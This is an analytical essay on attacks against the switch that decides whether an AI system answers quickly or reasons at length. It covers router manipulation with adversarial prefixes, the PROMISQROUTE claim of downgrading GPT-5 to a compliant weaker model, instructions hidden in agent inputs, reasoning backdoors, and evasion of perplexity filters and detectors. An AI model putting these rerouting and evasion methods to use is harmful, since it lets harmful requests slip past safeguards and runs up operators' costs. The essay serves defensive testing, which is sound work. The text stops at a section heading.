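# Attacks on the switch between fast and slow AI reasoning: testing and defending it

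## How an AI system decides how long to think

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in small units called tokens, each a word or part of one. Before answering, a reasoning model produces extra tokens, called reasoning tokens, in which it breaks the problem down and tries out approaches. OpenAI does not show these to developers who call its models from their own software, but it bills them as output, like the visible answer. Since long reasoning takes time and money, and many requests gain nothing from it, most current systems answer some requests almost at once and reason at length about others. The system needs some way to choose between the two, and an attacker can try to make it reason too little or too much.

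An easy request might ask for the command that lists the packages a programmer has installed with npm, a tool for managing JavaScript code. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025), GPT-5 spent about 250 tokens and ten seconds on this question, and its successor GPT-5.1 spent about 50 tokens and two seconds. Those totals include the answer, but GPT-5's answer was one short command, so nearly all of its 250 tokens must have gone on reasoning. A hard request might ask the model to find a fault in a large program that appears only under heavy load. OpenAI says its models may generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on difficult problems, and it advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together when they start out. Even 10,000 would be two hundred times what GPT-5.1 spent on the npm question.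 If a developer sets the cap on tokens too low, the model may reach it before starting the answer, and the developer still pays for the reasoning.

"Fast" and "slow" come from dual-process psychology, which distinguishes quick, automatic judgement from slow, effortful thought. Daniel Kahneman made the distinction popular in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). The analogy with AI is loose. On the fast path, a system handles a request with little or no reasoning, or with a cheaper model. On the slow path, it uses extended reasoning or a stronger model. The deliberation trigger is whatever chooses between the two paths.

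### Where the switch can sit

The trigger can stand in front of the models. A router is a small, cheap classifier that reads a request x and computes a score S(x), an estimate of how much the request would gain from the stronger model. The system then follows one rule:

use the strong model if S(x) ≥ t; otherwise use the cheap one.

The threshold t reflects a budget. An operator who can afford the strong model for a tenth of the traffic scores a sample of past requests and sets t at the value that a tenth of them reach. If p is the share of requests that reach t, the average cost of a request is

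C = (1 − p) · c_fast + p · c_slow.

Suppose a fast answer takes 50 output tokens and a slow one takes 3,300. The second figure comes from a worked billing example (3,000 tokens of reasoning and 300 of answer) in *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. If p, the share of requests that get slow answers, is 10%, the average is 375 tokens, and slow answers account for 330 of them. If p is 20%, the average is 700. Ignoring the price difference between the models and the small cost of the router, the bill depends almost entirely on p. The operator estimated p from ordinary traffic, and the rule does not keep it at 10% when people start writing requests designed to score high.

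The best-known router arrived with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 was a set of models of different strength and price with a router choosing among them (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*), though many users took it for a single model. Users complained within days, and OpenAI said that it had fixed buggy routing. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist whose lab has studied routing, told Goldman that he suspected the router of sending parts of one query to different models, which would explain answers that contradicted themselves, but he could not confirm it.

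A cascade puts the decision off. A cheap model answers first, a check judges the answer (by the model's own confidence, say, or by the agreement of several attempts), and only a poor-looking answer sends the request on to the stronger model. Every request now pays for the first attempt, so the cost becomes

C = c_fast + c_check + p · c_slow,

or 380 tokens plus the check on the figures above. For that small surcharge the cascade gets better evidence, because it sees an attempt at an answer where a router has to guess from the question. But the check looks for poor quality. If the cheap model complies fluently with a harmful request, the answer may look like a success, and the request never reaches the model that might have refused it.

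In a third arrangement, which Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, the model chooses for itself how long to think. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking*, its Claude models weigh the complexity of each request and reason only where they judge that it will improve the answer, so one conversation can contain turns with and without reasoning. Developers influence the choice through a setting called effort. At the lowest level, Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks. At "high", the default, it almost always reasons, and at the two levels above that it always does. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so even at low effort the model will reason about a sufficiently difficult problem, but less than it would at higher levels.

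The hard limit is a separate number, the maximum output per request, which covers both reasoning and answer. Anthropic notes that it applies to each request separately, so it does not limit a whole task. An agent, a model that works in a loop with tools such as a browser or a code runner, may make dozens of requests to finish one task.

Plain text can also affect when Claude chooses to reason. Anthropic tells developers that guidance in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) shifts the threshold for a whole conversation, and that a short sentence at the end of a user's message can encourage or suppress reasoning on that turn. The software around an agent can use this to request reasoning on planning steps and skip it on routine confirmations. Presumably, anyone else who can put text in front of the model can influence its reasoning the same way.

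A developer can try to take the choice away from the model by fixing its reasoning effort, but this works better on some models than others. Together AI, a company that hosts models for developers, sorts its reasoning models into those that always reason, hybrids with an on/off setting, and models with adjustable effort. Only the on/off setting guarantees an answer without reasoning, and fewer leading models now offer it. OpenAI offers effort levels from "none" to "max", but its GPT-6.2 models reject "none", and its models adapt their reasoning to the task at every level. Anthropic's older models accepted a fixed budget of reasoning tokens, but Claude Opus 4.7 does not. On these newer models, fixing the effort only narrows the range within which the model chooses how long to think.

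Products combine several of these triggers. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* describes three in ChatGPT: the Instant model chose when to reason, the Thinking model chose how long to reason, and a router named Auto chose between the two models. A tester who gets a quick answer from such a product cannot tell from outside which trigger caused it.

The settings can also change during testing. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at its lower settings and by mistake shortened the "Extended" setting too. It fixed the mistake on 4 February, according to its *Model Release Notes*, and the model kept the same name throughout. In December 2025, OpenAI had also stopped automatically switching users on its free and cheap Go plans to a reasoning model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*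 attributed this to cost, while The Decoder pointed to users who do not want to wait.

By autumn 2026, paying users could set the reasoning level with a slider, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, and business customers had a setting that lets ChatGPT add reasoning on its own in the fast mode. Usage limits can also cause a switch, whatever the request is. Someone who has used up an allowance for reasoning may find the conversation continuing on another model. Since October 2026, the fast and slow paths have also been less distinct. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 can begin its answer while it is still reasoning and add to it later. A reader may therefore act on the opening before the reasoning has finished.

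### A switch that looks for distress

All these triggers respond to difficulty, cost or the user's wishes. In September 2025 OpenAI announced one that would respond to risk. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) describes a plan to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI's reason was that, in its tests, its reasoning models followed safety rules more consistently and resisted adversarial prompts better. It had trained them by deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

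Later that month, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described how the first version worked. Routing happened message by message, a switch away from the user's model was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Because routing happens separately for each message, the trigger can detect or miss distress each time the user writes.

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI began sending conversations that showed distress to its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, when the user had selected Auto or a model without reasoning. OpenAI had updated GPT-5 Instant and stated that it now did "just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" on such questions. The system still detected distress but no longer switched to slow reasoning in response, so that help would come sooner.

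The evidence for this swap is weaker than the announcement suggests. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, the updated model met the company's standard 92% of the time, against 27% for its predecessor. On conversations about self-harm and suicide, the figures were 91% and 77%. These are large gains, but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) shows that the evaluations compared the August and October versions of the fast model. They did not compare the fast model with the slow one, and the routing change depends on that comparison. OpenAI also reported that the next fast model, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse than the October version on the mental-health evaluation. Any parity with the slow model would apply only to the October version, and OpenAI withdrew that model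 from ChatGPT in February 2026.

OpenAI's current handling of such conversations is less clear. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes a different approach: OpenAI trains ChatGPT to notice risk that builds up over a conversation, and gives it "safety summaries", short notes on worrying things the user wrote in earlier chats. The same month, OpenAI launched an optional feature through which automated systems and human reviewers can alert a person the user has nominated (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). Neither the May post on context nor the autumn guide to ChatGPT's models mentions a special route for conversations about distress, so the 2025 rule may have lapsed or may still apply unannounced. Anthropic names complexity as the factor Claude weighs when it decides whether to reason, and its guide contains no separate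 rule for sensitive subjects.

### Two ways to be wrong

Any trigger can wrongly leave a request on the fast path or wrongly send one to the slow path. With a router, lowering t makes the first error less common and the second more common. When the requests that need the slow path are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real cases. Messages showing distress are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In a million messages, a hypothetical detector that caught 90% of those messages and wrongly flagged 1% of all others would catch 450 of the 500 real cases and raise nearly 10,000 false alarms, so about one flag in 23 would be right. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and accepts some false positives in order to find enough of the real cases.

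Missed cases are harder for a company to count, because nothing flags them, but outsiders can test for them. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, linked a dozen teenage test accounts to parents' accounts and spent up to an hour on each writing to ChatGPT about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and that no alert reached the parents. OpenAI replied that alerts can take a few hours to start working after the accounts are linked, and that a technical fault may have added a delay. Parental alerts are separate from routing, but both depend on a system recognising distress in what somebody writes.

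An attacker may want either error. A suppression attack causes the first by keeping a harmful request on the fast path, in the hope that a quick look will pass what longer reasoning would catch. This helps the attacker only if longer reasoning does catch more, and OpenAI's October change shows that a provider may come to doubt this for a particular kind of request. An inflation attack causes the second by forcing needless reasoning, to waste another party's money or slow down a service for its other users. The attacker need not be the user, since an agent also reads web pages and files that strangers have written. The victim of an inflation attack can at least see the extra reasoning on the bill, but a successful suppression attack looks to the operator like an easy question that got a quick, cheap answer.

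## Defining the attacker and the property to protect

A claim that a trigger is "robust" is testable only if it specifies what the trigger must do, on which traffic and against whom. For example, a testable claim might be that a user who sends 500 requests a day and sees only the answers cannot get more than 60% of those requests onto the slow path. A tester can try to disprove this claim, and an operator can decide in advance whether 60% is affordable.

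*Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) already defines such a property for routers, called control plane integrity. In computer networking, the control plane decides where traffic goes, and the paper applies the term to any system that directs requests among several language models. Control plane integrity means that hostile inputs cannot subvert the system's routing decisions.

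### A ceiling on expensive requests

To tell whether an input has subverted anything, a tester needs to know what the operator intended. Shafran and colleagues call this intention the policy. For a router with one strong model and one weak one, number the requests from 1 to q, and let s_j be 1 if request j goes to the strong model and 0 if it goes to the weak one. The policy is then

(s_1 + s_2 + … + s_q) / q ≤ e.

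The share of requests that reach the strong model stays at or below e. The attacker wins by producing requests that push it above e.

If the attacker may send any request, every router that responds to difficulty will fail, because a thousand hard questions will break the policy even when the router works correctly. Shafran and colleagues therefore concentrate on a stricter setting, in which the attacker starts from a given list of requests and must alter them without changing them much or making the answers worse. If easy questions then go to the strong model, the router has reacted to something other than difficulty.

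The value of e also has to fit the traffic. Shafran and colleagues set four open-source routers to send about half of all requests to the strong model. Before any attack, the routers sent it between 57% and 81% of the requests from MT-Bench, a small set of open-ended questions. When the researchers applied a threshold tuned on ordinary chat requests to school mathematics and multiple-choice questions, about 98% went to the strong model. A tester therefore has to run the same requests with and without the attack, because a high share alone doesn't prove that the attack worked.

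Suppose a request costs 10 cents on the strong model and 1 cent on the weak one. At a half-and-half split, 1,000 requests cost 500 × $0.10 + 500 × $0.01 = $55. If an attacker gets all of them to the strong model, they cost $100. The amplification, measured against the bill the operator planned for, can be at most

c_strong / (e · c_strong + (1 − e) · c_weak),

which is 1.8 here. (On Unify, a commercial router set to a nearly even split, Shafran and colleagues raised the bill 1.7 times.) The more an operator hopes to save by routing, the worse this ratio becomes. With e at 10%, the planned bill is $19, and $100 is 5.3 times as much.

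The policy must also specify whose requests it counts. If an attacker sends 50 of the 1,000 requests and gets all 50 to the strong model, the strong model's overall share of requests rises only from 50% to 52.5%, which looks like an ordinary fluctuation. Counting by account makes the attacker easy to spot, because that account's share is 100%. Shafran and colleagues suggest watching for such users but note that an attacker can keep opening new accounts.

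This formula ignores how long the strong model thinks. That leaves a gap when the model sets its own reasoning length, which can vary enormously from one request to the next. The ceiling then has to apply to tokens. If r_j is the number of reasoning tokens spent on request j, the policy becomes

(r_1 + r_2 + … + r_q) / q ≤ b,

where b is the average that the operator is willing to pay for. In this case the worst possible bill depends on the cap on output per request, and it can be far more than 1.8 times the planned one.

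### A floor for harmful requests

Shafran and colleagues wrote their policy with cost in mind. They mention that rerouting might also help an attacker get past a system that uses several models to catch malicious content, but they leave that to future work. The safety counterpart below, like the token version above, is an extension of their formula and does not come from a published source. It turns the inequality round. Take only the harmful requests, n of them, and let s_j be 1 if harmful request j gets slow handling. The property is

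(s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / n ≥ d.

An operator can check the ceiling from ordinary logs. The floor is harder because nobody knows which live requests are harmful, and the trigger can't be relied on to identify them when it is the thing being tested. The tester has to send requests already known to be harmful and see which path they take.

A router can miss a reasonable floor even when nobody is attacking it. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) measured how often routers chose the stronger of two models on a test set built from 50 harmful requests. Three open-source routers did so for 4%, 8% and 48% of the harmful prompts, compared with 50% for random choice. Two commercial routers on Amazon's Bedrock service reached 69% and 10%. The router that scored 4% sent every problem in a set of trivial arithmetic to the strong model, so it seems to have routed by type of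 question much more than by difficulty or risk.

How much the floor is worth depends on the two models behind the trigger. Let D be the share of harmful requests that actually get slow handling, and let a_fast and a_slow be the rates at which the two paths give harmful answers. The share of harmful requests that succeed is

D · a_slow + (1 − D) · a_fast.

In tests by Kassem and colleagues, the weak model, Mistral-7B, complied with every harmful request. The strong model, GPT-4o, refused all the plainly worded requests but complied with 60% of those reworded with persuasion techniques. If 4% of the plain requests reach GPT-4o, the other 96% still succeed. If all the persuasive requests reach it, 60% succeed, and no trigger can lower that rate while GPT-4o is the strong model. Where the two paths are equally safe, as OpenAI claimed for conversations about distress, the floor adds no protection.

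A single number can also describe an attacker's power over the path. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) defines an attacker who can force a share α of requests onto the fast branch of a cascade, though it assumes this ability without demonstrating it. A tester can use α to work out how much forcing a trigger can tolerate. If slow handling normally catches a share D of harmful requests, and the forced requests are a fair sample of them, the share caught falls to D · (1 − α). A trigger that starts at 95% and must stay at or above 90% can tolerate an α of about 5%.

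### The path and the answer

These properties concern the route a request takes through the system, whereas most research on hostile inputs concerns the system's output. For example, an evasion attack slightly changes an input so that a classifier mislabels it, and a jailbreak gets a model to write something it should refuse. But someone attacking the route may want the answer to stay the same.

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) follows the US standards institute NIST in separating integrity, which concerns whether a system's output is right, from availability, which concerns whether people can use the service. Under that scheme, an attack that wastes computing time is an availability attack, even though it violates what Shafran and colleagues call control plane integrity. Gu and colleagues warn that a monitor that checks only the quality of answers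 may miss such an attack. In *Inference Cost Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), for example, planted documents multiplied the number of tokens a system used while its final answers stayed correct.

A suppression attack succeeds only if the disguised request reaches the fast path and the fast path then gives the harmful answer. If 80% of attempts reach the fast path and the model there complies with half of them, the attack succeeds through that path 40% of the time. A defender could not tell from the 40% alone whether to repair the trigger or the model, so a test should report both rates. It should also count harmful answers from the slow path separately, because the trigger correctly selected the slow path in those cases.

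### What the attacker wants, knows and controls

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, sort attacks on routers by aim: raising costs, lowering answer quality, and getting past safeguards. Shafran and colleagues add arbitrage, which means getting an expensive model at a cheap model's price.

| Aim | Where the attacker pushes requests | What the answer must be like | Property at risk |
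|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the victim's costs | Slow path | Anything, though a normal answer attracts less notice | Ceiling e or b |
| Get the strong model cheaply | Slow path | As good as the strong model can give | Ceiling e |
| Degrade another person's answers | Fast path | Worse than it should be | A floor for difficult requests |
| Get past safeguards | Fast path | Harmful and usable | Floor d |

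Arbitrage works whenever an application charges less per request than the strong model costs. Suppose the application in the example above charges 6 cents. On 1,000 ordinary requests it takes in $60, spends $55 and earns $5. If a customer gets all 1,000 requests sent to the strong model, they pay $60 for answers that cost $100 to produce, and the application loses $40. A vandal has less reason to do this, since causing the $40 loss would cost them $60, but on a free application they would spend almost nothing. Gu and colleagues ask researchers to report the attacker's cost and the victim's loss in the same currency, and to include the cost of finding the attack and of failed attempts. They found that most papers report only the victim's loss.

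The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the aim. A white-box attacker has the router's algorithm and parameters, which anyone can get for an open-source router. An attacker without them can attack a surrogate, a router of their own trained on similar data, and hope the attack also works on the target. In Shafran and colleagues' version, this attacker never contacts the target before the attack. Others can only send requests and observe the results, which may still reveal a good deal. *RerouteGuard* separates attackers who can read the scores a router computes from those who know nothing about the router. Gu and colleagues report that response times alone can guide an attack.

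Readers cannot tell from the usual labels which of these a test assumed. Shafran and colleagues call an attacker with a surrogate "black-box", while Gu and colleagues use the term for attackers who rely on surrogates, query feedback or timing. A test report should list what the attacker could see.

It matters, for example, whether the attacker knows which model is answering. In one experiment, Bhatti and Vaddina hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read. An attacker who knew that the agent ran on GPT-5.4 could pick the existing wording that this model noticed least, which cut the rate at which it flagged the instructions from 22.6% to 3.0%. Against the other models, this knowledge gave the attacker no advantage. Bhatti and Vaddina treat attackers with and without this knowledge as different adversaries and warn that a result against one does not transfer to the other. Products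 may reveal which model is answering, as OpenAI said ChatGPT would if asked.

Which text the attacker controls depends on the attacker's position. Users write their own requests, and Shafran and colleagues assume an attacker in this position, who controls part of the prompt. For attacks on cost and quality, *RerouteGuard* usually puts the attacker between the user and the system, adding text to other people's requests. This is a much stronger assumption, since the attacker must first get into the connection. Someone who writes a web page, document or tool description needs only a system that reads the material, not access to the connection.

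A supplier of training data can act even earlier by planting a backdoor, a hidden response that makes the model reason at length whenever a particular cue appears. Gu and colleagues note that a backdoor can affect many later inputs, whereas a hostile request has to be sent again each time. They argue that slowdown figures are not comparable unless researchers specify the attacker's access for each one. A tenfold slowdown that takes one public request is a more practical threat than one that requires tampering with the training data.

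### Who pays for the extra reasoning

Under per-token billing, the customer pays for every reasoning token. The customer is often a developer whose application serves other people, so a hostile user or web page can run up the developer's bill while the model's provider earns more. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks for language-model applications, describes the weakness as an application letting users run excessive and uncontrolled requests. People who inflate the reasoning on their own per-token account mostly hurt themselves, unless they slow down machines that other customers share.

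Per-token billing also makes the provider a possible attacker. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) describes ways a provider could lengthen the output it bills for, such as having a small model elaborate on each customer's request before the main model answers it. Hidden reasoning would make such padding harder to spot, because developers could count the tokens but not judge whether the task needed them.

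With a flat subscription, the provider pays for the extra computing and the attacker pays only the monthly fee. If a subscriber unknowingly triggers the extra computing by opening a hostile document, the subscriber also loses part of any usage allowance. Paying for the computing gives the provider a reason to keep reasoning short. Gizmodo saw this motive when OpenAI stopped switching free users to a reasoning model. Saving money this way is not an attack, but it could lower the share of harmful requests that get slow handling, just as a suppression attack would.

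An organisation that runs a model on its own machines pays for hardware and electricity rather than tokens, so an inflation attack costs it little while the machines have spare capacity. Once they are full, other users wait. This can happen without an attacker. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the launch of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, when heavy traffic and an underestimate of how much computation its reasoning would need saturated computing capacity and disrupted the service. For shared machines, Gu and colleagues recommend measuring how long innocent users wait during an attack, because the delay to the hostile request is a poor measure of the harm to everyone else.

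## Testing whether a router can be fooled

A separate router is easier to test than a model that decides for itself how long to think. The router makes its choice before any model starts to answer, so a tester can record the choice, change the request and record the choice again. NotDiamond, a commercial routing service, has a tool that returns the choice without sending the request on to a model, which makes the test almost free.

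Shafran and colleagues ran this kind of test on four open-source routers. All four come from one project, RouteLLM, and learned from people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, but they compute their scores differently. The similarity router gives more weight to votes on past questions that resemble the new one. The matrix-factorisation router represents each question and each model as a list of numbers and predicts how well the two will match. The BERT router uses a small, older language model to predict which answer people would prefer. The language-model router is a version of Llama-3-8B that the project trained to rate from 1 to 5 how much an expert would struggle with the question.

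The researchers set a threshold for each router on each of three benchmarks, aiming to send half the requests to the strong model. They tested the routers on 72 open-ended questions from MT-Bench, 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. None of these were used to train the routers or set the thresholds.

### One text for every request

A router learns to score text from the kinds of requests people normally write, so its scores for other text are more or less arbitrary. Anyone who can compute the scores can therefore search unusual texts for one that scores high. Shafran and colleagues produced ten such texts per router, each a short string of meaningless fragments, and placed the same string in front of every request. Their search needed the router's scores but not its threshold or the requests, and it took an average of 6 to 31 minutes per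 text on a machine with one graphics processor.

Between 73% and 100% of the requests that had been going to the weak model now went to the strong one, and the rate was 100% in six of the twelve combinations of router and benchmark. The lowest rate was for the language-model router on MT-Bench, where the strong model's share of all requests still rose from 57% to 88%. No request moved from the strong model to the weak one, so an attacker can add the text to every request without guessing which ones would otherwise go to the weak model.

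Some of these attacks succeed even without optimised text. When Shafran and colleagues used random fragments instead, they moved 97% of the similarity router's weak-model requests on MT-Bench. On MMLU, random fragments moved only 6% of the matrix-factorisation router's weak-model requests, while optimised texts moved 78%. Without a random-text comparison, testers can credit optimisation with an effect that random text would also have had.

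The strong model mostly ignored the added text. A few answers remarked on a jumble of characters before dealing with the question, and outright refusals were very rare. Scores on MT-Bench and MMLU barely changed, but that is weak evidence because the two models performed about equally well on MMLU and not far apart on MT-Bench. The mathematics problems are a better test because the strong model was much better at them. Accuracy rose from 44–50% to 63–67%, and from 62–68% to 85–90% with GPT-4 as the strong model, so a customer practising arbitrage would get better answers.

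### When the attacker cannot see the router

An attacker without access to a router can develop the text on a surrogate router. Shafran and colleagues tested every pairing of their four routers, and on average the texts moved 70% of weak-model requests to the strong model, compared with 94% when the attacker knew the target. Longer texts raised the 70% to 84%. These figures probably overstate the attacker's success against a private router, since all four routers were trained on the same data and a private router may have little in common with them.

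Commercial services are a harder test. In late 2024, Shafran and colleagues tried the 40 texts they had made for the open-source routers on three of these services, using the MT-Bench questions.

On Unify, the texts moved between 79% and 91% of weak-model requests to a stronger model, depending on which open-source router the texts came from, and moved no requests down.

NotDiamond already sent 82% of the unaltered questions to the strong model. The attack texts moved 15% to 21% of the remaining questions to the strong model and 1% to 3% of the strong-model questions to the weak one. In a set of 72 questions, the strong model gained two or three requests and lost one or two, a smaller effect than one would expect from the percentages alone. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the attack still works on NotDiamond but that the service is more robust than Unify.

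Without an attack, OpenRouter sent 96% of the questions to a cheap model. Nine of the 40 texts moved all of those questions to GPT-4o, which raised the bill from 3 cents to 25. The other 31 had no effect, so the average success rate of about 23% describes none of the texts. A real attacker would try the texts until one worked and then keep using it, so the best text matters more than the average one.

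### Pushing requests to the weaker model

A suppression attack tries to lower a router's score instead of raising it. Shafran and colleagues ran the same search with this goal, again letting the attacker see the scores, and the results were much more uneven. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang and colleagues later tested the same four routers with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. They call the three threats cost escalation, quality hijacking and safety bypass. To test safety bypass, they used 50 harmful questions, each in plain form and in four jailbreak versions, for a total of 250 prompts.

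| Router | Ordinary requests moved from weak to strong (Shafran and colleagues) | Ordinary requests moved from strong to weak (Shafran and colleagues) | Harmful prompts moved from strong to weak (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 90–100% | 9–48% | 45% |
| Matrix factorisation | 78–100% | 67–78% | 92% |
| BERT | 100% | 29–80% | 23% |
| Language model | 73–95% | 1–5% | 9% |

The ranges cover the three benchmarks, and in every column the attacker could read the router's scores. On the language-model router, the downward attack mostly backfired, moving between 21% and 55% of weak-model requests up to the strong model. Zhang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Adding text, especially rare words, tends to make a request look more complex, which raises the score the attacker is trying to lower. They also found that simple questions with an attack text in front were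 close to complex questions in the router's internal representations.

How much harm a downward attack does depends on the two models. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the 250 prompts and Mixtral to 76%. Zhang and colleagues set each threshold so that half of the prompts went to each model. On the matrix-factorisation router, the attack raised Mixtral's share to 96.2%, and the share of harmful answers rose from 42.8% to 73.4%. The formula given earlier for two paths of unequal safety predicts

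0.038 × 10.4% + 0.962 × 76% = 73.5%.

The match suggests that the added text changed the route but had little effect on how either model behaved once it received a prompt. It also means this attack can't push the rate above 76%. The rate rose only from 45.2% to 52.4% on the BERT router, and it fell by a point on the language-model router.

The half-and-half starting point is artificial because nobody sets a live router's threshold on a collection of harmful prompts. Kassem and colleagues found that a BERT-based router sent jailbreak attempts to weaker models even without any attack on its routing, so an attacker would have little need to manipulate it.

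Zhang and colleagues also tried readable texts, which a language model wrote after studying many example questions. These moved between 41% and 90% of weak-model mathematics problems to the strong model, and between 10% and 63% of harmful prompts to the weak one. The researchers call this attacker "box-free", meaning that the attacker knows nothing about the router. But they chose the example questions by their scores on the four routers under test, so someone with no access at all would probably do worse.

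### The claim about GPT-5

A more famous claim of a downward attack is Adversa AI's *PROMISQROUTE*, published on 19 August 2025. The security firm said that adding a short, ordinary phrase to a harmful request could make ChatGPT's GPT-5 router pass it to a weaker model that would comply. Some of the phrases signalled that a quick reply would do. The attacker needed neither a search nor access to the router.

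Adversa AI's evidence is a series of screenshots, with no count of attempts. In the most informative sequence, an elaborate jailbreak failed on the default setting but worked when the firm added a phrase. It failed again when the firm manually selected the Thinking model, which took almost a minute to refuse. Adversa AI inferred from the speed of the successful reply that a much smaller model had produced it. For an earlier exchange, the firm conceded that it could not be sure which model had answered.

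Several other explanations fit the same screenshots. A model's answers vary from run to run, so if a single model complied with this jailbreak 30% of the time whatever the phrase, about 15% of three-prompt trials (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7) would produce a refusal, a success and a refusal in that order. The answering model also received the phrase, which may have led it to reason less or to comply, with no change of route. And Adversa AI dates the start of its work to 8 August, when users were complaining about routing that OpenAI later said had been buggy.

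No independent reproduction seems to have been published. SecurityWeek's *GPT-5 Has a Vulnerability* presents the finding as fact, based on Adversa AI's account and an explanation from its chief executive, Alex Polyakov. Zhang and colleagues cite the finding as a practical case of rerouting, but they tested only the four open-source routers. They also cite the firm's estimate that routing saves OpenAI $1.86 billion a year, although the firm had warned readers not to take its cost estimates as ground truth. ChatGPT now runs on later models, so outsiders can't repeat the original test.

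Shafran and colleagues report that plain instructions to a router don't work well, but in their detailed results readable sentences changed a large share of routing decisions. They tried four wordings, each telling the router to treat the request as complex. One wording moved at least 98% of the BERT router's weak-model requests to the strong model on all three benchmarks. On the matrix-factorisation router, no wording moved any request to the strong model, and the four wordings moved between 31% and 100% of strong-model requests to the weak model, the opposite of what they asked for. On these routers, the direction of the change had little to do with the meaning of the words.

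That makes it plausible in principle that ordinary phrases could cause a downgrade, but it doesn't support Adversa AI's explanation that the router had learned to take such phrases at face value. GPT-5's router is private, and OpenAI may have trained it on signals quite different from people's votes. If so, the open-source results are weak evidence about it either way. A convincing test would have sent each prompt dozens of times with the phrase, without it, and with an unrelated phrase of the same length, and recorded which model answered.

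### Why filtering odd-looking text failed

Most of the optimised texts are gibberish, so an obvious defence is to block gibberish. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. Shafran and colleagues computed it with GPT-2, which is small enough to run on every request without using up the savings from routing. This worked well against the original attack. On the mathematics problems, one threshold caught 97% of the requests carrying a text made for the similarity router and wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary ones.

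They then assumed the attacker knew about the defence, and searched for texts that scored high with the router but were about as predictable as an ordinary question. At the same threshold, the filter caught none of the altered requests in the example they show. Across ten texts per router, the chance that an altered request was less predictable than an ordinary one averaged between 66% and 71% on the mathematics problems and between 50% and 55% on the other two benchmarks, where 50% means the filter does no better than guessing.

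The disguise made the attack less successful. On MMLU, success fell from 100% to 66% against the BERT router and from 90% to 59% against the similarity router. On MT-Bench, success against the language-model router fell from 73% to 51%, the lowest rate of all. The filter barely helped the matrix-factorisation router, against which success never fell by more than four points. The filter fails because the oddness it detects was a by-product of an unconstrained search, not what fooled the router, and many less odd texts also score high.

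On the mathematics problems, the readable attack texts that Zhang and colleagues used raised average perplexity only from 38.6 to 44.4, while the gibberish raised it to 113. Zhang and colleagues set their filter's threshold just above the highest perplexity of any legitimate request in their data, and the filter let through nearly every readable attack.

Other general-purpose defences did little better. Taking a majority vote of all four routers left the attack's success rate at 99% or more, since a text that fools one router tends to fool the others. Prompt Guard, Meta's jailbreak filter, stopped most attacks but also flagged nearly all honest requests. Shafran and colleagues considered having a capable model judge or paraphrase each request first, but did not test either idea. They thought both were impractical because the extra call could cost as much as using the strong model, and paraphrasing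 may also make the answer worse.

### A detector built for the purpose

Zhang and colleagues trained their own detector, also called RerouteGuard, to tell whether two requests are of the same kind (both honest or both altered) or of different kinds. It compares each new request with four known honest ones and blocks the request if it classifies most of the pairs as different. This takes 0.009 seconds, less time than any of the four routers takes to compute a score.

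Against the attacks it was built for, the detector was 99% or 100% accurate on every benchmark, and no attack succeeded in rerouting a request. The pairing matters, because a simpler version that judged each request alone wrongly flagged more than 85% of the honest MMLU and GSM8K questions. The test texts were new to the detector but came from the same three attack methods as its training texts. The tests also used only ordinary questions, so they don't show whether the detector would catch a harmful prompt being sent to the weak model.

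The paper reports a false-alarm rate below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. On a separate set of 11,421 genuinely complex questions, accuracy was 96%, so the detector blocked about one in 25 of the requests the strong model is meant for. If one request in a thousand were an attack, even a 2.5% rate would block about 25 legitimate requests for every attack. Sending flagged requests to the weak model would be gentler than blocking them, but it would send harmful requests where the attacker wants them to go.

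Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the detector. Those who could see the detector's verdicts and the router's scores, but not the internals of either, never succeeded. Those with full access succeeded in 26% to 32% of cases, compared with 86% to 99% without the detector. The reduction is large, but I would not rely heavily on either figure.

The zero comes from a single setting of the balance between fooling the router and fooling the detector, and the attack might do better at other settings. The formula for the full-access attack, as printed, rewards texts that the detector scores as more suspicious. This is probably a notation error, but it's worth checking the formula against the code before relying on the 26% to 32%. An average of 30% could also hide a few texts that nearly always work, as it did on OpenRouter.

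### What watching each user can catch

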